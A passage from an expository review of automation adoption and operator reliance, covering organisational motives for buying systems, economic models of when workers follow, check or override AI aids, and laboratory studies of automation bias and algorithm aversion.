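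*Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) had already described the same conflict in offices. A bank installed a system to do routine credit calculations for its twenty analysts, and six months later none of them had used it. Bill collectors at another company could not ignore their system, because it chose their accounts and kept sending more however many they finished. Some entered work they had not done. Managers saw high productivity figures, but the money coming in each month did not match them. The system's designers had modelled it on a veteran manager who believed people no longer wanted to work.

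Such field studies show how a struggle over control can produce both neglect and pretended use, but not how often it does. Burton-Jones examined 186 articles in leading information-systems journals that cited Zuboff's book. He found that 153 cited it only in passing, and wrote that nobody had tested the theory.

### Formal and real authority

An adopter can want control over its workers' decisions without being hostile to the workers. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A supervisor may have the right to overrule a claims handler, but if he knows nothing about the claims, he will approve whatever she proposes, which gives her the real authority.

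In their model, the supervisor learns enough to make the best decision for the firm with probability E, and that decision is worth B. If he learns nothing, the handler's proposal goes through. She learns enough to make a useful proposal with probability e, but she proposes what suits her, which is also best for the firm with probability α. Leaving aside the cost of gathering information, the firm can expect to gain

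EB + (1 − E)eαB

A program that scores claims raises E, because the supervisor can now judge a claim without asking the handler. It also gives the handler less reason to investigate, since her findings matter only when the supervisor has none of his own. Suppose B is 100, the program raises E from 0.2 to 0.5, and the handler's effort falls to match, so that e is 1 − E in both cases. If her interests coincide with the firm's 60% of the time, the firm's expected gain rises from 58 to 65. If they coincide 90% of the time, it falls from 78 to 73, because the firm loses more from her reduced effort than it gains from the supervisor's new knowledge.

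An adopter may even prefer a system that is less accurate than its operators can be. For example, a claims handler might get 90% of claims right when she does her best for the insurer. But in a fifth of claims she pays to avoid arguing with an angry customer, and half of those payments are mistakes, so overall she is right 82% of the time. The insurer would do better with a program that is right 85% of the time, even though she is capable of 90%.

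The insurer gets this benefit only if the handler cannot overrule the program, since she would otherwise do so for angry customers. An adopter with this motive cares a great deal about whether operators use the system, and will probably forbid overrides or make them tiresome. Operators may then follow a system they rightly distrust.

Removing operators' discretion also means losing their knowledge. Managers who locked the speed dials had formal authority over the cut, but they still needed machinists to make the parts. Changing what operators gain from each decision may work better than taking the decision away. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans (2020) show in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that an employer may also choose a less reliable AI for nearly the opposite reason, to keep the person making an effort.

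### Legitimacy, imitation and fashion

Adopters who want outside approval, unlike those who want control, may not need operators to use the system. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many procedures because outsiders regard them as the proper way to run things. Data processing, one of their examples, makes an organisation look rational and modern whether or not it is efficient. Funders and regulators are more willing to support an organisation that looks that way.

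A procedure that impresses outsiders may get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations deal with this by decoupling, which means keeping the official procedure in place while staff work in their own way. Managers help by not inspecting too closely. Marta, the claims handler who clicks "score reviewed" and then decides from the file, is an example. The auditor sees a reviewed score on every claim, the customers get sensible decisions, and nobody has a reason to ask what she does with the score.

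In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations become so alike. Sometimes a government or a powerful customer requires a practice, and sometimes professionals bring it from their training. Managers facing uncertainty also copy organisations that seem successful, and DiMaggio and Powell expected more copying where people understand a technology poorly. They noted that early adopters often want better performance, but once a practice is common, organisations may adopt it mainly to look legitimate.

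Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker found signs of this shift among US cities that adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. Where states did not require the rules, a city's characteristics predicted whether it adopted them early, but not whether it adopted them late. The late adopters do not seem to have been responding to their own needs. The finding may not apply as well to automation, because a hiring rule costs less to adopt and ignore than a machine does.

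Eric Abrahamson's *Management Fashion* (1996) describes how consultants, business schools and the business press compete to supply techniques that look both rational and new. Managers who want to seem up to date have to keep changing techniques. The theory predicts that organisations will buy and abandon techniques in waves that need not follow how well the techniques work.

Managers may also copy others to protect their careers, as David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). In an invented example based on their model, half of all executives are good judges of software and half are poor, but nobody, including the executives themselves, knows which are which. A program has a 50% chance of working. Good judges who see a demonstration predict the result correctly 80% of the time, and they all make the same prediction because they notice the same things.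 Poor judges do no better than chance. An insurer's executive thinks the program will fail, but a rival's executive has just bought it.

Everyone will eventually find out whether it works. If observers assume that both executives acted on their own judgment, these are the chances they will give that the insurer's executive is a good judge:

| | She buys it too | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The program works | 65% | 13% |
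| The program fails | 46% | 53% |

Refusing would make her look only slightly better than buying and being wrong if she turned out to be right, and would badly damage her reputation if she turned out to be wrong. The two executives' opinions cancel out, so the program is still as likely to work as to fail, and her expected rating is 56% if she buys and 33% if she refuses. She therefore buys a program that she would have rejected on her own. If observers realise that she would have copied her rival anyway, they learn nothing from the purchase and still rate her at 50%.

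The result depends on good judges thinking alike. If two executives disagree, at least one of them is not a good judge, but if they make the same choice and it fails, both may be good judges who had bad luck. If good judges made their mistakes independently, failing alongside others would give an executive no protection, and there would be no reason to copy them.

These theories help explain how an organisation can be content with a system that nobody uses. Regulators, investors and future employers can see that a company has bought a program, but they can rarely see what a claims handler does with its scores. Actually using the program also means paying for training and disrupting work, and it may reveal that the program is bad. A usage quota may not solve this, because the organisation can use the resulting figures for display too.

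However, decoupling works only if the outsider does not depend on the result. In the 1950s, the Air Force pressed for a single programming language, APT, partly so that contractors could exchange programs. Many aircraft plants already had simpler languages that worked, and they resisted. Senior managers wanted the Air Force's business and enforced the exclusive use of APT, although it remained unreliable for a long time. The plants could not adopt APT in name only, because programs in another language would not have served the Air Force's purpose.

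Imitation can also be sensible. If ten competitors have bought a program and kept it, that is some evidence that it works. Managers who learn from this evidence will produce the same wave of purchases as managers who fear standing alone, so purchase records alone cannot distinguish the two motives. Managers who are trying to learn should later ask earlier buyers how their staff got on with the program, and drop it if their own staff ignore it, while those who fear standing alone should keep it for as long as their competitors do.

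### Misjudging the machine and the operator

Adopters may sincerely but wrongly expect a system to work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, traced one such mistake to designers who see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. But designers make errors too, which Bainbridge called a potentially major source of operating problems. They also leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, despite considering the operator unreliable.

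Automation then makes those tasks harder. Manual skill fades without practice, so an operator who has watched a process for months may be clumsy when a fault calls for unusual actions. Watching is also difficult, because even highly motivated people can attend for only about half an hour to a display where little happens. If the adopter bought the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, asking the operator to check those decisions makes little sense.

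An adopter who overlooks these problems will overestimate the savings. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. If so, a plant's early results would be better than its results under the next generation of operators.

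Even unbiased estimates can lead to disappointment. Suppose the insurer compares three programs, each of which would really save $100,000 a year. Its estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of $30,000. The insurer buys the program with the highest estimate, which will be about $25,000 too high on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. Salesmanship and executives' hopeful forecasts can increase the overestimate. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who developed numerical control, warned that it would pay only if programming became cheaper. According to Noble, salesmen said little about this, and many buyers who believed them went bankrupt.

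Accident records can also make operators look worse than they are. Investigators record the accidents they attribute to human error, but nobody files a report when an operator corrects a machine. If a plant's operators cause two incidents a year and prevent twenty, the record may contain only the two. A manager who relies on that record will expect too much from replacing the operators with automation.

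These mistakes can lead to overreliance, since operators who have lost their skills may have to leave the work to the machine. They can also lead to disuse. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present, so a manager who visited by day would have seen the system in full use. She also cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

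Designers who distrust operators are sometimes right. Bainbridge accepted that some failures develop within seconds, too fast for anything but an automatic response. She explains how automation can disappoint but does not measure how often adopters misjudge it. Adoption based on an honest mistake should be easier to correct than adoption for other motives, because an adopter who wanted the system to work has a reason to repair or remove it, provided that someone checks whether it works.

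Adopters can be too cautious as well as too hopeful. In *What Use is Technology If No One Uses it?*, Roberts, Millar and colleagues (2021) interviewed 37 people about how companies decide whether to adopt new technology for offshore oil and gas. They were interested in "gatekeepers", the managers and technical specialists who can let a technology into a company or keep it out. Personal incentives, such as promotion or the fear of losing a job, came up in 27 of the interviews, and fear that the technology would fail came up in 14. One interviewee complained that people got excited about a technology without thinking about what they would have to change to use it.

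Roberts and colleagues warn that these counts do not show how much each factor matters. Their sample included consultants and start-up staff as well as gatekeepers, but only three end-users. An industry body that promotes new technology sponsored the study and helped recruit the interviewees, so the sample may have favoured people who think the industry is too slow.

The interviewees mostly explained why companies do not buy. According to one interviewee, the biggest obstacle was an "absolute refusal to be the person to go first", and many companies in the industry prefer to be the second or third to use a technology. Managers who fear failing alone, as in Scharfstein and Stein's model, would behave this way. The same fear could make them quick to buy once their competitors have.

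## Models of when an operator should follow, check or ignore an aid

Once an insurer has bought a claims program, its handlers must decide on every claim whether to follow the program, check it or ignore it. Researchers model this choice much as economists model the purchase, by comparing the benefits and drawbacks of each option. Here the drawbacks are the time and effort the operator spends and the blame she may face. In these models, a sensible operator may ignore an accurate aid or follow one she distrusts.

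### Alarms that are nearly always false

Two rates describe an alarm's accuracy. The hit rate is the share of real events that set it off, and the false alarm rate is the share of cases without an event that set it off. When the alarm sounds, the operator needs to know how likely it is to be true, which also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which a real event occurs.

Suppose a fraud alarm has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and one claim in 1,000 is fraudulent. Among 100,000 claims, 100 are fraudulent, and the alarm goes off for 95 of them. It also goes off for 4,995 (5%) of the 99,900 honest claims. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are for fraudulent claims.

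If the seller demonstrated the same program on a sample in which half the claims were fraudulent, 95% of its alarms would be true. An executive who saw the demonstration and a handler who has used the program for a month could therefore form opposite opinions of it from their own experience.

A handler who investigates every alarm will find one fraud for every 54 investigations. If each investigation costs the insurer $50 of her time, it spends about $2,700 per fraud found. That is worthwhile if a typical fraud costs $10,000. If a typical fraud costs $1,000, it is not, and ignoring the alarms is not disuse. The handler's incentives may also differ from the insurer's. If her manager counts the claims she clears and not the frauds she finds, she has reason to ignore even alarms that the insurer would benefit from investigating.

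A designer who takes the base rate into account may still set the threshold low. Suppose raising the threshold cut the false alarm rate to 0.5% and the hit rate to 80%. About 14% of alarms would then be true, but the program would miss 20 frauds in 100,000 claims instead of five. With a fire alarm, those extra misses could matter far more than thousands of wasted checks. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should go off whenever the chance of an event exceeds about 0.1%.

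That reasoning assumes that operators respond. If they answer only one alert in five, picked at random, the alarm with the 95% hit rate leads them to 19% of the events. The less sensitive alarm would lead them to 80% if they answered it every time. A designer who expects blame for every miss, but not for alerts that operators ignore, may still choose the more sensitive alarm.

### Blame

Suppose a handler thinks the program is 40% likely to be right about whether to pay a claim. Her manager punishes overriding a correct program three times as hard as following a wrong one. Her expected blame is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 if she overrides the program and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she follows it, so she follows it even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

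Reversing the penalties can produce disuse. Suppose the handler thinks another program is 60% likely to be right, and her manager punishes following a wrong program three times as hard as overriding a correct one. Her expected blame is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 if she follows the program and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she overrides it, so she overrides it even though she trusts it more than her own judgment.

If F is the penalty for following a wrong program, O is the penalty for overriding a correct one, and p is the chance that the program is right, she should follow it when

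p > F/(F + O)

The threshold is 50% when the two mistakes carry equal penalties, 25% under the first manager and 75% under the second. When her confidence in the program is between 25% and 75%, what she does depends on her manager's penalties. Training that raised her confidence from 30% to 70% would therefore not change her decisions under either manager. If she also cares about treating customers correctly, and minds both mistakes equally, the threshold moves back towards 50%.

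Operators may be blamed more for overriding an aid than for following it, because an override often leaves a record with the operator's name on it. Someone who follows bad advice can blame the machine. But a doctor who signs a diagnosis may have to answer for it personally, whatever the software recommended.

Liability rules can also affect how accurate the machine is. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model how courts should divide liability for harm between an AI system's manufacturer, who chooses its accuracy and price, and its user. If the user bore all the liability and overrated the system, the manufacturer might have little reason to pay for more accuracy.

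### Paying people to check

Operators can often check an aid's output before they decide. Suppose a check takes effort that an operator values at 1, always finds an error if there is one, and earns her a bonus only when it does. If the aid is 90% reliable, one check in ten finds an error, so checking is worth her effort only if the bonus exceeds 10. At 99% reliability, the bonus must exceed 100.

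If the program is right in 99% of cases, a bonus of 100 paid only for correcting its errors averages 1 per case. But an employer that sees only whether the final decision was right cannot distinguish a handler who corrected the program from one who accepted a correct output unread, so it has to pay the bonus for every correct decision. It then pays about 100 per case for a check that costs the handler 1.

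Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a worker who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches an error with probability q(e). The final output is right with probability

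1 − p(1 − q(e))

A worker's effort affects the probability of a correct output only when the AI errs, so it makes less difference to the worker's pay as errors become rarer. Suppose the AI errs with probability p, and when it does, a worker exerting effort e still delivers a correct output with probability q(e) = e. Effort costs the worker e²/2, and the employer pays R for each correct output. The worker's best effort is then Rp, up to a maximum of 1. To keep effort at 0.8, the employer must pay 8 per correct output if the AI is 90% reliable and 80 if it is 99% reliable.

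Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort from a risk-neutral worker grows at least in proportion to 1/p. They also prove a lower bound on the cost of more elaborate schemes, such as bonuses for overall accuracy or for agreeing with other workers. This bound grows more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p, but still without limit.

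If the employer keeps pay the same while the AI improves, the final outputs can get worse. With pay fixed at R = 8, an AI that is 90% reliable leads to effort of 0.8, and 98% of outputs are right. At 95% reliability, effort halves and only 97% of outputs are right. Dell'Acqua's earlier paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, develops a model in which a more accurate AI can also lead to worse results.

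Employers may also not pay for checks that are worth making. At 99% reliability, a check that costs 1 is worthwhile if an error would cost more than 100. But an employer that must pay 100 per case will pay for checks only if an error would cost more than 10,000.

These results assume that pay depends only on whether outputs are right and cannot fall below zero. If the employer could fine the handler slightly more than 100 for each error she let through, she would check every case and never pay the fine, because her checks never fail. The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit works somewhat like a fine, which may be one reason organisations rely on blame to keep people checking. An employer could also pay only for corrections, but it would have to establish the right answer in about 100 cases for each correction it rewarded, and workers who prefer steady pay would want extra pay for the wait between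 corrections.

Existing wages can also cover some of the cost, if part of them depends on accuracy. Suppose a handler earns $3 a claim and values the effort of a check at 10 cents. At 90% reliability, the insurer could make $1 of her pay depend on accuracy, but at 99% the amount would have to be $10, which is more than the $3 she earns.

Because of this paradox, a firm may rationally delay adopting advanced AI, rely on it alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. The initiative suggests that the paradox helps explain why many AI projects stall after early success, but gives no figures for how many do so for this reason.

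Checking costs less if people know where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose a program is wrong on 1% of claims, and all its errors are among the 5% of claims that involve theft. It is then wrong on a fifth of theft claims, so a bonus just above 5 would make those worth checking, and nobody would need to check the rest. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls knowing when to let the AI take a task a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its output.

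Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors by making the AI give a wrong answer on a small share of tasks, and pay the worker a bonus for each one corrected. In the simple case above, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying 16 for each correction would keep effort at 0.8, at an average cost of 0.64 per task, however reliable the AI was. The worker must not be able to recognise planted errors without checking, and somebody must stop any missed ones from reaching a customer or patient. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on polling and protein data, but assumed that workers respond to pay as the model predicts.

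Real workers may not behave exactly as these models predict. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment in which targeted bonuses improved joint results but could also make people rely less on an AI that was better than they were.

### Doing the work by hand

The contracting model assumes that the worker starts from the AI's output. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), the worker can do the task by hand, delegate it to the AI without checking the result, or delegate it and check. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. The employer cares about the outcome but cannot dictate which option the worker chooses.

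In the paper's illustrative figures, the worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65%. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer, who also bears 30% of the worker's effort costs. Delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, which reduces the worker's expected payoff by 1.4. If doing the task by hand has an effort cost of 2, she gains 0.6 by delegating. The employer loses 2.6 from the worse results and saves only 0.6 in effort costs.

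A better AI can also make the employer worse off. Suppose another worker is poor at spotting the AI's errors, and doing the task by hand takes her effort worth 1. When the AI is 65% reliable, she does the task herself because she would lose 1.4 by delegating it. If the AI improves to 70%, she would lose only 0.7, so she delegates the task and her success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

Getting better at checking can backfire in the same way. If this worker learns to catch about 35% of the original AI's errors, it becomes just worthwhile for her to delegate tasks and check the results, but her tasks are then done correctly 74% of the time instead of 75%. If her checking improves further, both she and the employer gain.

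Huang and colleagues prove that small differences in ability can cause abrupt switches between manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation. If delegating one task benefits the worker, delegating every similar task does too, so she delegates all or none. The switch becomes gradual if each additional task is more burdensome to delegate than the last. Time limits can make careful checking or manual work impossible, which pushes workers towards unchecked delegation.

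Huang and colleagues used the records of one clinician, who read 38 chest X-ray cases, to show how real data could fit the model. The clinician was right on 17 cases alone and on 15 with the AI, which was right on 14 by itself. Working with the AI took about a third less time. The model predicts this trade of accuracy for effort, but a difference of two cases is weak evidence, and they do not present it as a test.

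### Misjudging what the AI can do

The worker in the basic version of that model knows how reliable the AI is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, study workers who do not. Their worker sets up a project, lets the AI attempt it and reviews the result. Because the worker's hours are limited, time spent reviewing one project is time taken from others. A project succeeds with probability

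1 − e^(−αs − t)

Here, s is the AI's scale, t is the time spent on review, and α measures how well scale translates into success on this kind of task. Workers can infer s from the version or the price, but they may misjudge α.

Suppose a worker has 100 hours, each project takes an hour to set up, and an hour of review would fix 63% of the AI's failures. The worker chooses the review time they expect to produce the largest number of successful projects. In the table, a worker who overrates the AI believes α is twice its true value, and one who underrates the AI believes it is half that value.

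| | AI's success rate without review | Rate the worker expects | Projects attempted | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 47 | 31.8 |
| Smaller AI, overrated | 18% | 33% | 65 | 33.8 |
| Larger AI, overrated | 29% | 50% | 100 | 29.3 |
| Larger AI, judged correctly | 29% | 29% | 62 | 38.2 |
| Larger AI, underrated | 29% | 16% | 53 | 37.6 |

The worker who overrates the larger AI stops reviewing and completes fewer successful projects than with no AI. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox. It holds only over a certain range, because further improvements in the AI raise output again once the worker has stopped reviewing. Workers who underrate the AI benefit as it improves, but more slowly, because they spend too long on each project.

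The paradox depends on poor feedback, because a worker who expected half the projects to succeed would surely notice that only 29% did if anyone reported the results. Qi and Wang argue that misjudgments persist because tasks vary widely and new models arrive within months. They also cite a "verification bias" identified by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, in which people learn whether the machine was right only when they follow its advice. This bias explains lasting disuse better than lasting overreliance, since people who follow a bad machine see it fail.

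Even a worker who judges the AI correctly may not do what the firm wants. The firm pays for the AI on every project, so it would prefer the worker to take on fewer projects and review them more. A worker who underrates the AI reviews more, so correcting that belief can reduce the firm's profit.

### Three sources of error

Beck and colleagues described three ways of choosing wrongly, which call for different remedies. Qi and Wang's overconfident worker makes an appraisal error, misjudging what the options are worth. Accurate figures on the AI's performance could correct this error.

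The handler who distrusts a program but follows it to avoid blame makes an action error, because she knowingly takes the option that is worse for the insurer. Her manager would have to change the penalties to prevent this.

All the models above assume that operators know their options, so they leave out recognition errors, in which operators do not realise that they have a choice. A real handler may not know that she can reopen a claim the program has closed, and a bonus will not change her behaviour until somebody tells her she can.

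### Habit, fatigue and lost skill

In these models, each case is a fresh decision and checking always takes the same effort. But after accepting 500 correct outputs, a person may accept the next one out of habit. Checking also becomes more tiring as a shift goes on. If people can watch an uneventful display for only about half an hour, as Bainbridge reported, even a generous bonus may not keep them attentive all day.

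People may also do a poor job of combining the AI's opinion with their own. The Wharton article describes research by Alex Moehring and collaborators on radiologists who gave the AI's predictions too little weight and did not allow for the overlap between its information and their own. Qi and Wang's formula leaves out this second mistake because it assumes that the worker's success at fixing a project is independent of the AI's.

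Skill loss makes today's choice affect tomorrow's options. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a model in which people gain skill only from cases that they work themselves and the AI would have got wrong, and lose it on cases that they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work this share of cases:

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

If skill fades a tenth as fast as it grows, staff must work half the cases themselves to stay able to work without an AI that fails 10% of the time, and 91% of cases if the AI fails 1% of the time. A department that adopted the more reliable AI to save labour would have to give up most of the saving to maintain its staff's skill.

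These figures depend heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking a correct output. If such a check builds half as much skill as working on a case the AI gets wrong, the required share at a 1% failure rate drops from 91% to 17%.

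## Laboratory experiments on following and ignoring automated aids

In a laboratory, researchers can make an aid fail on purpose and count how many people notice. Employers can rarely count this, because they seldom know which outputs were wrong. Researchers can also give the aid to some people and not to others, which separates its effect from that of a dull or difficult task. However, the participants are usually students or online workers who use the aid for an hour or two and have a few dollars at stake.

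### Watching an aid while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant routine were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those with a changing one.

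According to Dzindolet and colleagues, the constant routine caught 87.5% of malfunctions at the high reliability level and about 56% at the low level, and participants over-relied on it at both. Strong trust in the routine can hardly explain this, since the less reliable version missed almost half of all malfunctions. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The problem was probably attention, because people who are busy steering look less at whatever a machine already monitors. A routine whose performance keeps changing may draw their attention back.

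Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that terms such as "over-reliance" can reflect a misunderstanding of the causes and lead to remedies that do not work. Training, for instance, cannot give a busy operator more time to look at the display. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not prevent it. An employer who automates monitoring so that staff can take on other duties creates the conditions in which participants in these experiments performed badly.

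### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information, can cause two kinds of error. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the aid did not detect it. A commission error occurs when a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulator with and without an aid. *Automation*, a report by Skitka to NASA, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment. Each of 80 students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Over the eight flights, each student had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering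 its red zone.

Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The unaided students' score on the last six events is calculated from their total.

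| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to about 11 more of the events the aid announced correctly, and to about six fewer of those it got wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless said the results should set off alarm bells about modern cockpits. On these figures, the aid would do more harm than good only if the events it got wrong mattered nearly twice as much as the others. That could well be true in a real cockpit, where an aid built for expected problems is likely to fail on strange ones.

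The aid was right about 94% of the time, but the students estimated its accuracy at about 82%, so a high opinion of it does not explain why they relied on it. They still followed its wrong instructions in almost two thirds of cases, although a glance at a gauge would have shown the mistake. Students who made more errors of both kinds were more likely to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task.

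Skitka's team tested ways to reduce automation bias with 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. Having a partner, being told to verify everything and seeing the word "verify" on the screen made no detectable difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, so the trained students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. It did not reduce omission errors. The 2010 review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, though training did weaken it in this experiment.

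Blame, at least from an experimenter, may also have less effect than the models suggest. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots of planes with electronic cockpit displays and found that making them accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that had not been there, so an operator's honest account of having checked may be wrong.

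### Betting against a better aid

Dzindolet and colleagues found apparently opposite results depending on when people saw the aid's answer. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. A program called a contrast detector also gave an answer. When students saw the detector's answer before giving their own, they erred on 27% of the slides it got wrong and 13% of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues call this overreliance on the aid "misuse".

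In other experiments, students gave their own answers before seeing the detector's. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count on ten randomly chosen slides, with each correct answer earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Even among students who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% chose their own answers.

The second result is clear disuse, but the first is weaker evidence of misuse. Always following a good enough detector would be sensible, even though it would mean being wrong every time the detector was wrong. Students had detectors that were right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. If the two error rates also applied to the 90% detector, students using it would have relied on it too little, because they would have been wrong on about 14% of slides, compared with 10% if they had always followed it.

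Pride and a sense of fairness explain some of the bets, so not all of this disuse came from distrust of automation. Nearly a quarter of the students in one experiment said they trusted the detector less than themselves. Others felt that a reward should depend on their own work, and they gave this reason more often when the aid was another person (44%) than when it was a machine (17%).

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies of students at Cameron University. Before using an automated detector, students predicted that it would make about 14 errors in 200 slides, compared with 46 for a human aid. Such high expectations are easily disappointed, and participants who had seen an aid make errors distrusted even a reliable one, unless they knew why it might err. Knowing why increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.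 An adopter who explains a system's mistakes may therefore reduce disuse of a good system or increase misuse of a bad one.

### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether this preference arises from seeing the algorithm err. In the first of its five studies, 361 people used application data to predict how business students had ranked in their class. A statistical model predicted the same ranks. One group first saw how 15 of their own forecasts turned out, a second saw the model's results, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

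People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The result held in a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also held when people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's.

The effect was sometimes modest. The biggest study had 1,036 participants. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right, 55% of the people who had seen the model's results bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

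Some of the lost confidence was justified. In the business school study, people who had seen no results guessed that the model would be within five percentiles 47% of the time. People who had seen only the model's results guessed 28%, which was closer to the true figure of about 18%. But participants did not apply the same standard to themselves. On average, those who had seen both sets of results put the model at 37% and themselves at 32%, when the true figures were about 18% and 14%. Although they still believed that the model was better, most of them bet on themselves, which cost them about 40 cents.

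Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggesting that people prefer human forecasters, whose accuracy varies more, because they want a chance of an excellent forecast. This explanation does not fit every task, since participants in the airline study thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right.

A wish for some control may also affect whether people use automation. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. This suggests that the managers who locked the speed dials on numerically controlled machines may have made machinists less willing to rely on the programs.

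### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All of them then received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Participants moved an average of 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to other people. Participants also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice when they predicted the popularity of songs (37% against 21%) and whether one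 stranger would find another attractive (38% against 26%).

Three differences in design explain most of the conflict with Dietvorst and colleagues:

- Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the 2015 studies, people who had seen no results also chose the model more often than they chose a human forecaster, so the two sets of findings agree on this point.
- Most of Logg and colleagues' participants were in effect comparing an algorithm with another adviser, whereas most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were comparing it with themselves. People typically move only 30 to 35% of the way towards anyone's advice. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people, the preference for the algorithm weakened if the alternative was the participant's own estimate.
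- A person can move a third of the way towards an algorithm's answer and still feel in charge. Dietvorst and colleagues asked for an all-or-nothing choice.

A claims handler's circumstances are closer to those in the 2015 studies, because she sees the program's mistakes and the alternative is her own judgment. Logg and colleagues also found that experienced professionals, including people working in national security, relied on algorithmic advice less than the public did, which made their judgments less accurate.

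Even specialists overestimate people's general aversion to algorithms. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to give the algorithm 14 percentage points less weight than human advice. An employer who shares this belief might spend money persuading staff to accept algorithms when they actually object to errors they have seen. *In Praise of Computation*, a 2025 paper, found people about equally divided when they had to choose between a human and an algorithm in various settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about the two options, but many others did not.

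### How radiologists combine an AI's reading with their own

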